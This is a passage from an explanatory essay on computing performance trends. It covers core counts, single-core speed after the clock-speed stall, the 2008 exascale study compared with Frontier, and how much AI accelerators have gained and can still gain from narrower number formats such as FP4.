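The 24-core desktop chip has eight large cores and 16 small ones, close to the mixed design Hill and Marty's model favoured. Intel's mainstream desktop line stayed at four cores from the mid-2000s until 2017. Hill and Marty noted the same pattern in laptops. Apple's MacBook Pro had two cores in 2006 and four in 2017.

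Servers did far better. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) dates server processors with more than ten cores to the early 2010s and the first with over a hundred to the early 2020s. Servers therefore reached the predicted hundreds of cores, but several years later than they would have by doubling every two years. No general-purpose processor has reached the predicted thousands, and *General-Purpose Multicore Architectures* (2024) still describes the larger designs as having dozens of cores.

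Most of the difference between desktops and servers comes from software. A web server can give each extra core a share of the requests without changes to the program, whereas most desktop programs hardly speed up above four or eight cores. Server buyers will also pay for more cooling. AMD rates its 192-core chip at 500 watts, several times the rating of server processors in 2005.

### The speed of a single core after 2003

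While core counts rose, individual cores kept getting faster, though much more slowly than before. John Hennessy and David Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture* charts processor speed on the SPEC benchmarks over four decades. Blog posts about the chart by Cadence, a chip-design software company, put growth at over 50% a year from about 1985 to the early 2000s, then 23% a year, and later 12%. Growth is slower still in the chart's last segment.

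| Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1986–2003 | 52% |
| 2003–2011 | 23% |
| 2011–2015 | 12% |
| 2015–2018 | about 3.5% |
| 2018–2024 | roughly 10% (estimate) |

Compounding these rates gives an eightfold gain from 2003 to 2015. At 52% a year, the gain would have been about 150-fold, so cores in 2015 were about 18 times slower than the old trend implied. Hill and Marty estimate the gap at about 20 times.

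The last row comes from manufacturers' figures. AMD claimed gains in work per cycle of 15%, 19%, 13% and 16% for its four designs between 2019 and 2024, which multiply to 1.8×. Its highest desktop clock rose from 4.3 to 5.7 GHz over the same period, a gain of 1.3×, which brings the total to 2.4×. But Intel's best chip of 2018 was perhaps a quarter faster than AMD's, so the fastest core on sale became only about 1.9 times as fast in six years, or 11% a year. Company averages tend to overstate the gains, so 10% is a fair round number.

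The flat last segment was a poor basis for a long forecast. It covered only three years, when Intel, the market leader, was stuck on its 14-nanometre process and AMD had only just become competitive again. Speed grew 3.5% a year in that segment, a rate at which it doubles only every 20 years. In 2018 this looked like the end of the line, and Hennessy and Patterson labelled it that way in their lectures, with a question mark.

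Most of the recent gains come from doing more work per cycle. Nehalem could take in four instructions per cycle, and AMD's 2024 design takes in eight. Branch predictors are more accurate, and some chips carry a second layer of silicon with extra cache. All of these use more transistors, which newer processes still supply, but under Pollack's rule performance grows more slowly than the number of transistors.

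Clock speed has also risen slowly. The highest rated speed of any desktop processor on sale in 2026 appears to be 6.2 GHz, which Intel's Core i9-14900KS reached in March 2024. That is 63% above the 3.8 GHz of late 2004, or 2.6% a year, compared with about 30% a year before the stall. Intel's next desktop generation was slower, at 5.7 GHz. IBM's mainframe processors, which have unusually elaborate cooling, ran at 5.5 GHz in both 2012 and 2025.

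Much of the 63% comes from using the power budget better. The 6.2 GHz figure applies to one or two cores for short periods. On an eight-core chip with seven cores idle, the eighth could in principle use eight times its normal share of the power, which by the cube rule would double its clock. In practice, the high voltage would damage the transistors well before the clock doubled. Makers also test each chip to find its best cores, and better gates have allowed slightly lower voltages.

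A one-time source of gains that is nearly used up can therefore keep adding a few percent a year for decades. A 2004 forecast that clock speed would never rise again would have been 39% too low by 2024. The 2001 roadmap's forecast of clock speed in 2016 was 550% too high.

### The exascale study, a forecast made after the stall

Supercomputer designers had to plan around the stall from the start. In 2007 DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked a panel led by Peter Kogge whether engineers could build an exascale computer by 2015, which would do a quintillion (10¹⁸) arithmetic operations per second, about a thousand times as many as the best computers of the time. DARPA wanted it to fit in 500 racks and use 20 megawatts.

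The panel reported in 2008. *Exascale Computing* (Kogge, 2009) describes its most ambitious design, which needed 166 million cores in 583 racks. Each chip had 742 cores running at 1.5 GHz, slower than an ordinary desktop processor. *The Tops in Flops* (Kogge, 2011) explains that the panel assumed a 0.5-volt supply, half of what was then usual, to save power. The machine would still use 67 megawatts, and a later study put its power use nearer 500 megawatts.

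The main problem was moving data. Kogge expected the energy for one operation to fall from 70 picojoules to between 5 and 10 within a decade. Fetching the numbers from memory and storing the result would take far more, so a conventional design would need 1,000 to 10,000 picojoules per operation, or 1 to 10 gigawatts for the whole machine. The panel concluded that 2015 was out of reach. In his slides, Kogge dated a machine that followed the existing path to "at best 2020ish", and in 2011 he wrote that it might not be possible in the foreseeable future. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Architectures and Technology for Extreme Scale Computing*, the report of a December 2009 workshop, already gave 2018 as the target.

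In May 2022, Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first machine to pass the mark in the Top500 ranking. Two Chinese machines had reportedly passed it the year before, but their owners didn't submit results.

| | 2008 design, for 2015 | Frontier, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.5 GHz | about 1.7 GHz (graphics processors) |
| Operations per clock cycle, whole machine | about 0.7 billion | about 1 billion |
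| Racks | 583 | 74 large cabinets |
| Power | 67 MW | 21 MW |
| Energy per operation | 67 pJ | 19 pJ |

The panel was nearly right about the clock and the parallelism. Once the clock had stopped growing, a thousandfold gain had to come almost entirely from doing more operations at once, and dividing 10¹⁸ operations per second by a plausible clock speed gives the number needed per cycle. The panel was also right that 2015 was impossible, and its "2020ish" was off by only two years.

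The 2008 panel's power estimate was three times too high, mainly because Frontier arrived seven years later than the design was meant for. Going from 67 to 19 picojoules in seven years requires improving by 20% a year. Frontier's builders also did much of what the panel had recommended. For example, the 2008 design attached memory directly to each processor, and Frontier's graphics processors have memory stacked beside them in the same package.

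Kogge also worried that a machine a thousand times faster might do only 10 to 100 times as much useful work. Real applications used 5 to 10% of a supercomputer's peak capacity, and he expected that share to fall as the number of cores grew. The Top500 list ranks machines by a test that suits them unusually well. On HPCG, a test built to resemble programs that fetch scattered data, Frontier reaches about 14 petaflops, just over 1% of its ranked speed. HPCG is deliberately harsh and many programs do much better, but the gap shows why peak speed is a poor estimate of what a replacement can deliver.

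### Pricing a replacement

A forecaster can estimate the gain from a replacement by applying Amdahl's law to everything its users run instead of to one program. The share f is then the fraction of today's computing time spent on work that suits the new hardware and that someone will adapt to it.

Suppose a new kind of chip is 20 times as fast on suitable work, 60% of a data centre's computing time is suitable, and the owners rewrite half of that. Then f is 0.3, and the data centre as a whole becomes 1.4 times as fast. If the chip were 100 times as fast, the result would still be about 1.4. Rewriting all the suitable programs for the original chip would raise it to 2.3. In most cases, users' willingness to adapt deserves more attention than the manufacturer's advertised speed.

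| Replacement for clock speed | Work it reaches | Who pays to adapt | What limits it next |
|---|---|---|---|
| More desktop cores | separate tasks, and programs that their authors have split up | the authors of each program | serial work, then power |
| More server cores | many unrelated requests | almost nobody | power and memory speed |
| Graphics processors | the same steps on large amounts of data | users with huge repeated calculations | power and moving data |

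Programmers had to rewrite their software to benefit from extra cores, and the developers of a word processor had little reason to do so. A laboratory that runs one simulation for months has a strong reason, because the rewritten code saves machine time whenever it executes. Adoption is therefore quickest where a few programs use most of the computing time.

The last column matters because a replacement may draw on the same resource that stopped its predecessor, as cores did with power. Hennessy (2020) argued that energy rises with the number of active cores, so performance has to rise with it, which Amdahl's law makes very unlikely. By Borkar's figures, the power budget allows about 1.35 times as many cores in each manufacturing generation, and each core runs about 6% faster. Perfectly parallel work therefore speeds up 1.4-fold per generation, not twofold, and ordinary programs gain less.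 All of these inputs were public by 2010, when some researchers were still planning for a thousand cores.

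## Apply the steps to number formats in AI accelerators

AI accelerators are chips designed to run neural networks, the programs behind today's AI systems. A neural network contains many adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts the weights using large amounts of data, and inference runs the finished network to produce answers. Both consist mostly of multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the products.

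Designers can speed this up by giving each number fewer bits. In 2012 programmers ran neural networks in FP32, a 32-bit floating-point format. Floating point is binary scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and others for the exponent. Accelerators now also support two 16-bit formats (FP16 and BF16), FP8, INT8 (8-bit whole numbers) and FP4. A number needs at least one bit, so designers can't keep gaining speed this way indefinitely, much as they couldn't shorten the clock cycle below a minimum length.

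### A thousandfold gain and its factors

In the talk *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally (2023), charted the inference speed of single Nvidia chips. The speed rose from 3.94 trillion operations per second on the 2012 K20X to 4,000 trillion on the H100, released about ten years later. Dally split the gain into four factors.

| Factor | What changed | Gain | Gain per year over ten years |
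|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | FP32 to FP16 to INT8 | 16× | 1.32× |
| Complex instructions | one instruction multiplies two small matrices instead of two numbers | 12.5× | 1.29× |
| Process | 28 to 5 nanometres | 2.5× | 1.10× |
| Sparsity | the chip skips half of the weights, which engineers have set to zero | 2× | 1.07× |
| All four | | 1,000× | 2.0× |

Without the number formats, the gain would have been 62.5×, or about 1.5× a year. The manufacturing process alone would have given 1.1× a year. A 2025 essay in the newsletter The Chip Letter spreads the full gain, number formats included, over 11 years, which works out to a little over 1.8× a year.

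Complex instructions are also a one-time gain, so it would be a mistake to forecast 1.5× a year once the gains from number formats run out. They save the energy a chip uses to fetch and decode each instruction. For a single multiply-and-add, this overhead was 20 times the energy of the arithmetic. In *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, a lecture published in June 2026, Dally put the overhead of current chips at about 11%. Removing all of it would make them at most 1.11 times as efficient.

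In Dally's split, 13% of the doublings came from process gains, the only ones that recur with each manufacturing generation. In Intel's processors from 1992 to 2000, about half came from faster gates.

### Why fewer bits give more speed

Long multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. Multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers this way takes 32 × 32 = 1,024 one-bit products, and multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 64, so a quarter of the bits requires one-sixteenth of the work.

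Addition and data movement benefit less than multiplication from using fewer bits. Patel (2024) notes in *Neural Network Quantization & Number Formats From First Principles* that an adder's work grows only in proportion to the number of bits, so at 8 bits and below the adder makes up a growing share of the total work. The energy needed to move a number across the chip is also proportional to its number of bits.

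Dally's slides include energy measurements by Horowitz for chips made at 45 nanometres. An FP32 multiplication takes 3.7 picojoules and an addition 0.9, for a total of 4.6. An INT8 multiplication takes 0.2 picojoules, and adding the result to a 32-bit running total takes 0.1. The FP32 operations therefore use about 15 times as much energy, close to Dally's 16×. His figure is a fair estimate of the energy saved in the arithmetic, but this saving isn't the same as the gain in a chip's speed.

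### What the split overstates

The same energy figures can be used to check the combined factor for formats and instructions. An FP32 multiply-and-add on its own takes 4.6 picojoules plus 30 for the instruction, or 34.6 in total. An INT8 multiply-and-add inside a matrix instruction, with the 16% overhead that Dally lists, takes about 0.35 picojoules. The saving is about 100-fold, half the 200-fold (16 × 12.5) that Dally attributes to the two factors.

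Higher power use probably explains the gap. *Deep Learning Hardware* (Dally, 2022) gives 300 watts for the 2012 generation, and the H100 uses 700. Dally's chart measures speed, so a chip that draws 2.3 times the power can score higher on it without being more efficient. None of the four factors covers power, and multiplying 100 by 2.3 gives 230, which is close to 200.

The two factors also depend on each other. If every instruction still did a single multiply-and-add, going from FP32 to INT8 would have cut the energy by 12%, from 34.6 to 30.3 picojoules. Narrow formats saved a large share of the energy only because matrix instructions had removed most of the overhead.

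Another test is to run one chip in several formats. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, publishes peak speeds for well over a hundred chips. The table covers the steps from the K20X to the H100. Its figures come from Epoch AI, except for the last row, which comes from Dally. Tensor cores are Nvidia's matrix-multiplying circuits, and TF32 is a format that keeps 19 of FP32's 32 bits.

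| Chip and format | Trillion operations per second | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| K20X, FP32 | 3.9 | |
| H100, FP32 | 67 | 17× |
| H100, tensor cores, TF32 | 490 | 7.3× |
| H100, tensor cores, FP16 | 990 | 2× |
| H100, tensor cores, INT8 | 2,000 | 2× |
| H100, INT8, skipping zeros | 4,000 | 2× |

Halving the bits from 16 to 8 doubles the speed rather than quadrupling it. Nvidia's 2020 A100 chip shows the same pattern from 8 bits to 4. It does 1,248 trillion operations per second in INT4, compared with 624 trillion in INT8, and twice as many per watt.

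Using fewer bits certainly made INT8 four times as fast as TF32. It also contributed part of the 7.3× gain, which combines the effects of adding tensor cores and cutting the format from 32 bits to 19. To reach Dally's 16×, the shorter format would have to account for another factor of four within that 7.3×, or about 70% of the gain counted in doublings. That is possible, but nobody can confirm it from published speeds.

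Epoch AI's averages over many chips are lower than the H100's figures. On average, TF32 is about 6 times as fast as ordinary FP32, FP16 on tensor cores 11 times and INT8 13 times. Epoch AI also says the H100 is 59 times as fast in INT8 as in FP32. Its table gives 30 times (2,000 ÷ 67), so the 59 evidently includes a doubling from skipping zeros. Many buyers don't get that doubling, because engineers must first prune the network (set weights to zero) and usually retrain it.

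Epoch AI estimates that FP16 speed across all makers has grown 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. It credits tensor cores and narrower formats with about half of the overall improvement since their introduction. Dally attributes 77% of the doublings to formats and instructions. The two shares differ partly because they cover different chips and periods, and partly because larger, hotter chips raise FP16 speed but are not in Dally's list.

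In any number format, an accelerator's peak speed is higher than the speed a user gets. Patel says that the H100 hits its power limit before it reaches the 2,000 trillion operations per second listed on its data sheet.

### How much is left below four bits

Going from 32 bits to one takes five halvings. Chipmakers have made three, which brought them to four bits. The last two would together make chips 4× faster if speed is inversely proportional to the number of bits, or 16× faster if it is inversely proportional to the square of that number.

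A chart in Dally's slides shows arithmetic taking 47% of the energy in a research accelerator. We can use this share to make a middle estimate if we assume that arithmetic energy falls with the square of the number of bits and the remaining energy falls in proportion to that number.

| Step | Proportional | Mixed estimate | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits to 2 | 2× | 2.6× | 4× |
| 2 bits to 1 | 2× | 2.4× | 4× |
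| Both | 4× | 6.2× | 16× |

The mixed estimate is generous, because chips add up the products in a wider format that doesn't shrink when the inputs do. The A100 evidence points to the first column.

Narrow formats are also inherently less precise. An FP4 number can take only the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with a plus or minus sign. Nvidia's version, NVFP4, groups numbers into blocks of 16 and stores one 8-bit scale factor with each block. If the largest number in a block is 0.48, the scale is 0.08. Dividing another number in the block, 0.13, by that scale gives 1.6, which rounds to 1.5 and is converted back to 0.12. If the block also contains 4.8, the scale is 0.8, and 0.13 becomes 0.16, which rounds to zero.

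Such outliers would do more harm in larger blocks, and smaller blocks would need more scale factors. With blocks of 16, each four-bit number takes 4.5 bits, including its share of the scale factor. With the same scale factors, two-bit numbers would take 2.5 bits and one-bit numbers 1.5. Going from four bits to one would therefore reduce memory and data movement by 3× instead of 4×.

### What models lose at four bits

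Engineers measure the damage from narrow formats mainly by the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. A token is a word or part of a word, and engineers also count training text in tokens.

NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes the longest published 4-bit training run at that time, a model with 12 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens. The researchers trained the same model in FP8 for comparison. The NVFP4 model's loss was less than 1% higher than the FP8 model's for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. The two models scored about the same on most tests.

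| Tests | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning | 68.99 | 69.82 |
| Mathematics | 86.20 | 86.88 |
| Multilingual | 77.93 | 80.24 |
| Programming | 59.52 | 56.67 |
| Commonsense | 77.29 | 76.75 |

The researchers suspect that noise explains the drop in the programming score. Noise could equally explain the gains in other rows, since nobody expects coarser arithmetic to make a model better at languages.

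A year later, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training*, combined the best parts of several methods and tested the result on two models, each trained on a trillion tokens. One had 8 billion parameters, and the other had 30 billion but used only about 3 billion for each token.

| Model | Compared with | Final loss gap | Improvement on the 2025 method |
|---|---|---|---|
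| 12 billion (2025) | FP8 | slightly over 1.5% | |
| 8 billion (2026) | BF16 | under 1.2% | 0.24 points |
| 30 billion (2026) | BF16 | under 0.81% | 0.36 points |

None of these runs used four bits throughout. The 2025 group kept 16% of the main layers in BF16, because training failed when all of them used FP4. Agrusa and colleagues kept the last 15% in BF16. When they put every layer of the 8-billion model in FP4, training failed after 300 billion tokens, even with the better method. They take this as a sign that some layers need more precision than any of the error-reducing techniques they studied can restore.

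They also found that the ranking of methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker methods often looked better at first. Short experiments can therefore catch a method that fails outright, but not one that slowly loses accuracy. This matters for claims about one- and two-bit formats, which mostly come from small models. *QuEST* (2025), for example, reports stable training down to one bit for the weights and the activations (the values that pass between layers).

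Inference is easier than training to do in low precision because it doesn't compute gradients, the small corrections that training calculates for every weight. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 with most of their weights in a 4-bit format. Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 2B4T, a 2-billion-parameter model, uses only −1, 0 and 1 for its weights but 8 bits for its activations.

Rounding a finished model gets harder as models improve. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) found that the damage grows with the amount of training data, and that past some point more data makes the rounded model worse. Similarly, a study by Ouyang and colleagues, cited in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024), found that larger or undertrained models tolerated rounding better than fully trained ones. A number format that is safe for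 current models may therefore do too much damage to later ones.

### Whether the next halving would pay

The layers that stay in BF16 limit the speedup of a whole training run, as Amdahl's law describes. Suppose every layer takes the same time in BF16 and 15% of the layers stay in that format. Nvidia's GB200 runs FP4 at 4 times its BF16 speed and the newer GB300 at 6 times, while both run FP8 at twice their BF16 speed. The last row adds an imaginary chip that runs a 2-bit format twice as fast as the GB300 runs FP4.

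| Chip | Narrow format against BF16 | Whole run against BF16 | Whole run against FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200, FP4 | 4× | 2.8× | 1.4× |
| GB300, FP4 | 6× | 3.4× | 1.7× |
| Imaginary, FP2 | 12× | 4.5× | 2.3× |

The imaginary chip is twice as fast as the GB300 on paper, but it makes the whole run only 1.3 times as fast. Even with infinitely fast narrow arithmetic, the run could be at most 6.7 times as fast as in BF16. Keeping the sensitive layers in FP8, which Nvidia also considers acceptable, would raise all these figures.

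The loss gap has a price too. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind published a formula that predicts loss from the number of parameters, N, and of training tokens, D:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E, A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. With DeepMind's values, doubling the computation for a model like the 8-billion-parameter one lowers its loss by about 1.8%. Closing a gap of 1.2% would therefore take about 1.6 times the computation, which leaves roughly half of the GB300's 3.4× advantage over BF16. By the same rule, closing the 12-billion-parameter model's 1.5% gap would take about twice the computation, more than FP4 saved compared with FP8.

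This calculation is a rough guide, because its constants come from other models and data, and the test scores suggest a smaller loss of quality. Nvidia also found that switching to BF16 for the last part of training narrows the gap, though it makes training somewhat slower. But the calculation suggests that FP4 training is already close to the point where the loss of quality offsets the savings.

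Researchers have tried to locate this point. Kumar and colleagues treat a model in a narrow format as if it had fewer parameters than it does. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) uses the same idea, with a curve on which each extra bit adds less than the one before. The best width then depends on how much each parameter costs. If cost is proportional to the number of bits, a 2-bit format is better than a 4-bit one only when a 2-bit parameter is worth more than half as much as a 4-bit parameter, since the same money buys twice as many. If cost is proportional to the square of the number of bits, a 2-bit parameter only has to be worth more than a quarter as much.

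*QuEST* found that 4 bits was slightly better than 3 on this trade-off and better than every wider format. The gain from narrower formats would then peak at about the width that chips have already reached, much as program speed peaked at a certain pipeline depth. Kumar and colleagues concluded that training larger models in lower precision may be the best use of a fixed amount of computation. But the best width depends on the training method, and *QuEST* improved on the method behind their estimates. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) notes that this subject is still understood mostly empirically, so no theory yet establishes how low the best width can go.

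### What the newest chips gain from formats

A forecaster reading a chipmaker's roadmap should first check whether the old and new chips use the same number format. The table applies this check to the H100 (2022) and Blackwell Ultra (2025), the GPU in the GB300. It uses Epoch AI's speeds and Nvidia's ratios, and leaves out sparsity.

| | H100 | Blackwell Ultra | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon dies in one package | 1 | 2 | 2× |
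| FP16 speed per die, in trillions | 990 | 1,250 | 1.26× |
| Narrowest format, compared with FP16 | 2× (FP8) | 6× (FP4) | 3× |
| Peak speed, in trillions | 2,000 | 15,000 | 7.5× |

In three years, each die became only 26% faster at the same format. More than half of the doublings came from FP4, and most of the rest from putting two dies in one package. Part of the FP4 gain probably came from reassigning silicon from INT8, which a designer can do only once. Epoch AI lists the same FP16 speed for the GB200 and Blackwell Ultra, but FP4 speed rose from four times the FP16 speed to six times, while INT8 speed fell from 5,000 trillion operations per second to 160 trillion.

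The next generation of Nvidia chips can't repeat this gain if it stays at four bits. In January 2026 Nvidia announced that a Rubin package would perform 50,000 trillion NVFP4 operations per second in inference and 35,000 trillion in training. These are 3.3 and 2.3 times Blackwell Ultra's figure, with no reduction in bits. AMD's figures for its MI455X show the usual doubling of speed when the number of bits is halved, from 20,000 trillion operations per second in FP8 to 40,000 trillion in FP4.

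Google's chips were one step behind Nvidia's in number format. Google's Ironwood chip of 2025 has a peak of about 4,600 trillion operations per second in FP8, and Epoch AI lists the previous generation, Trillium, at 920 trillion in BF16. Halving the number of bits accounts for a factor of 2 in this fivefold gain, and other changes to the chip account for a factor of 2.5. Google could still gain from moving to FP4 after Nvidia had already taken that one-time gain.

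Vendors' charts often combine these sources with memory bandwidth and the number of chips in a rack. After Nvidia's March 2026 conference, Lockwood (2026), who says he is no expert in AI, complained in *GTC 2026 recap* that the company had made its quantitative case with "convoluted plots". For a clearer comparison, a buyer can ask for the speed of each chip in one format, without sparsity.

### How long a new format takes to spread

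A new format speeds up AI work only when developers use it. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) identified the training format of 272 notable models. FP16 and BF16 were each used in half of new models by about the third year and became the default within five years. Epoch AI expected from this pattern that FP8 would become standard around 2028, and that 4-bit training would follow if developers can keep it stable.

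Many leading companies no longer publish their training formats, and early adopters tend to be large developers, so the real pace of adoption may be faster. In its 2025 report, Nvidia already described FP8 training as widely adopted, though it sells the chips that support it.

The H100 brought FP8 in 2022, so Epoch AI's date of 2028 implies six years from hardware to standard practice. If FP4 also takes six years from Blackwell's arrival in 2024, it will become standard around 2030. A doubling spread evenly over six years adds only 12% a year to the speed of the average training run. Average speeds can therefore keep rising for years after chipmakers introduce their last useful format.

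### Where the comparison with clock speed fails

In 2001, engineers who agreed on the Pentium 4's clock speed could still differ by a factor of three on the number of gate delays in its cycle, and so on how much of the gain remained. By contrast, it is clear how many halvings remain for number formats, because a 4-bit format can be halved only twice before it reaches one bit. But it is uncertain whether models would be good enough at those lower precisions to make the halvings usable.

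A deeper pipeline made a chip hotter, and by 2004 the extra heat cancelled the benefit. A narrower number format reduces the energy of each operation, so heat gives designers no reason to stop. They may stop because models become less accurate, and that loss varies by model, layer and task. Formats would then stop narrowing at different widths, whereas in 2004 one limit stopped every desktop chip at about the same speed. Inference might settle at two or three bits while training stays at four, with some layers at eight or 16.

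AI developers can also train a model to suit a number format, whereas programmers couldn't make a Pentium 4 run cooler at 10 GHz by rewriting their software. In quantization-aware training, developers round the weights during training so that the model learns to work with coarse values. The improvement by Agrusa and colleagues of a quarter to a third of a point in about a year shows that the limit can move, unlike the 60-millivolt limit on leakage. However, the results on rounding finished models suggest that longer training raises the narrowest usable width again.

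Number formats also take longer to adopt than faster clocks did. A buyer of a faster Pentium got most of the benefit on the first day with existing software, so the stall was visible as soon as new chips stopped getting faster. With formats, a forecaster has to track the narrowest format in new hardware separately from the formats in published training reports, because the hardware formats will level off years before the ones used in training.

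### The case for further gains

Dally is confident that AI chip speed will keep growing fast even as transistor shrinking slows, Merritt reports in *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on Nvidia's blog. Asked after his 2026 lecture what comes after NVFP4, Dally said that designers "can go quite a bit less than four bits" and that Nvidia had plans he couldn't discuss. He also said that arithmetic coding can store symbols in less than one bit each. He admitted that the easy steps were over, but saw room for "a bunch of doublings".

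Arithmetic coding saves memory and data movement, but a chip would still have to decode the numbers before multiplying them, so the coding doesn't extend the gain in arithmetic beyond one bit.

His better argument is that better-designed formats get more accuracy from the same number of bits. In the lecture he said that clipping rare large values at the best threshold makes four bits nearly as accurate as six. Per-block scale factors add about another bit of accuracy. A 4-bit format that stores logarithms has a worst rounding error of 9%, compared with 13% for floating point and 33% for whole numbers. Multiplying numbers stored as logarithms takes only an addition, though adding them is harder.

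Some of these ideas have reached products. Nvidia's researchers published per-block scaling in 2021, and it became part of NVFP4 in Blackwell. Others, such as logarithmic numbers, haven't. Dally listed them among future gains in 2022 and 2023, but in 2026 he said they still hadn't been a big commercial success because floating point is almost as good. He works for Nvidia, whose sales depend on continued gains, though he is open about the weakness of its process gains. These ideas don't add halvings beyond the two that remain, but they make it more likely that designers can use those two.

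In theory, sparsity leaves more room for gains. Current chips skip two weights in every four, and Dally suggested in 2022 that networks could keep as few as 10% of their weights, a further 5× reduction. In the same slides, he called it "surprisingly difficult" to get a real energy saving from sparsity.

The table combines his factors for the ten years after Blackwell. The low case assumes only one more halving works, at the proportional rate. The high case uses the most optimistic value for every factor.

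| Factor | 2012 to 2022 | Next ten years, low | Next ten years, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 2× | 16× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 1× | 1.1× |
| Process | 2.5× | 2× | 2.5× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 1× | 5× |
| Total | 1,000× | 4× | 220× |
| Per year | 2.0× | 1.15× | 1.7× |

The process row uses Dally's 2022 estimate of a further 2× to 2.5×, for which he gave no timeframe. The table leaves out larger packages, higher power, faster memory and bigger racks, all of which can add speed, as well as any new ideas. In the high case, two further halvings of bit width at the proportional rate of 2× each, another doubling from sparsity and a process gain of 2.25× would give 18×, or about 1.3× a year. Even that is slower than the growth in the decade Dally described in 2023, and it depends on one-bit arithmetic working without losing accuracy.
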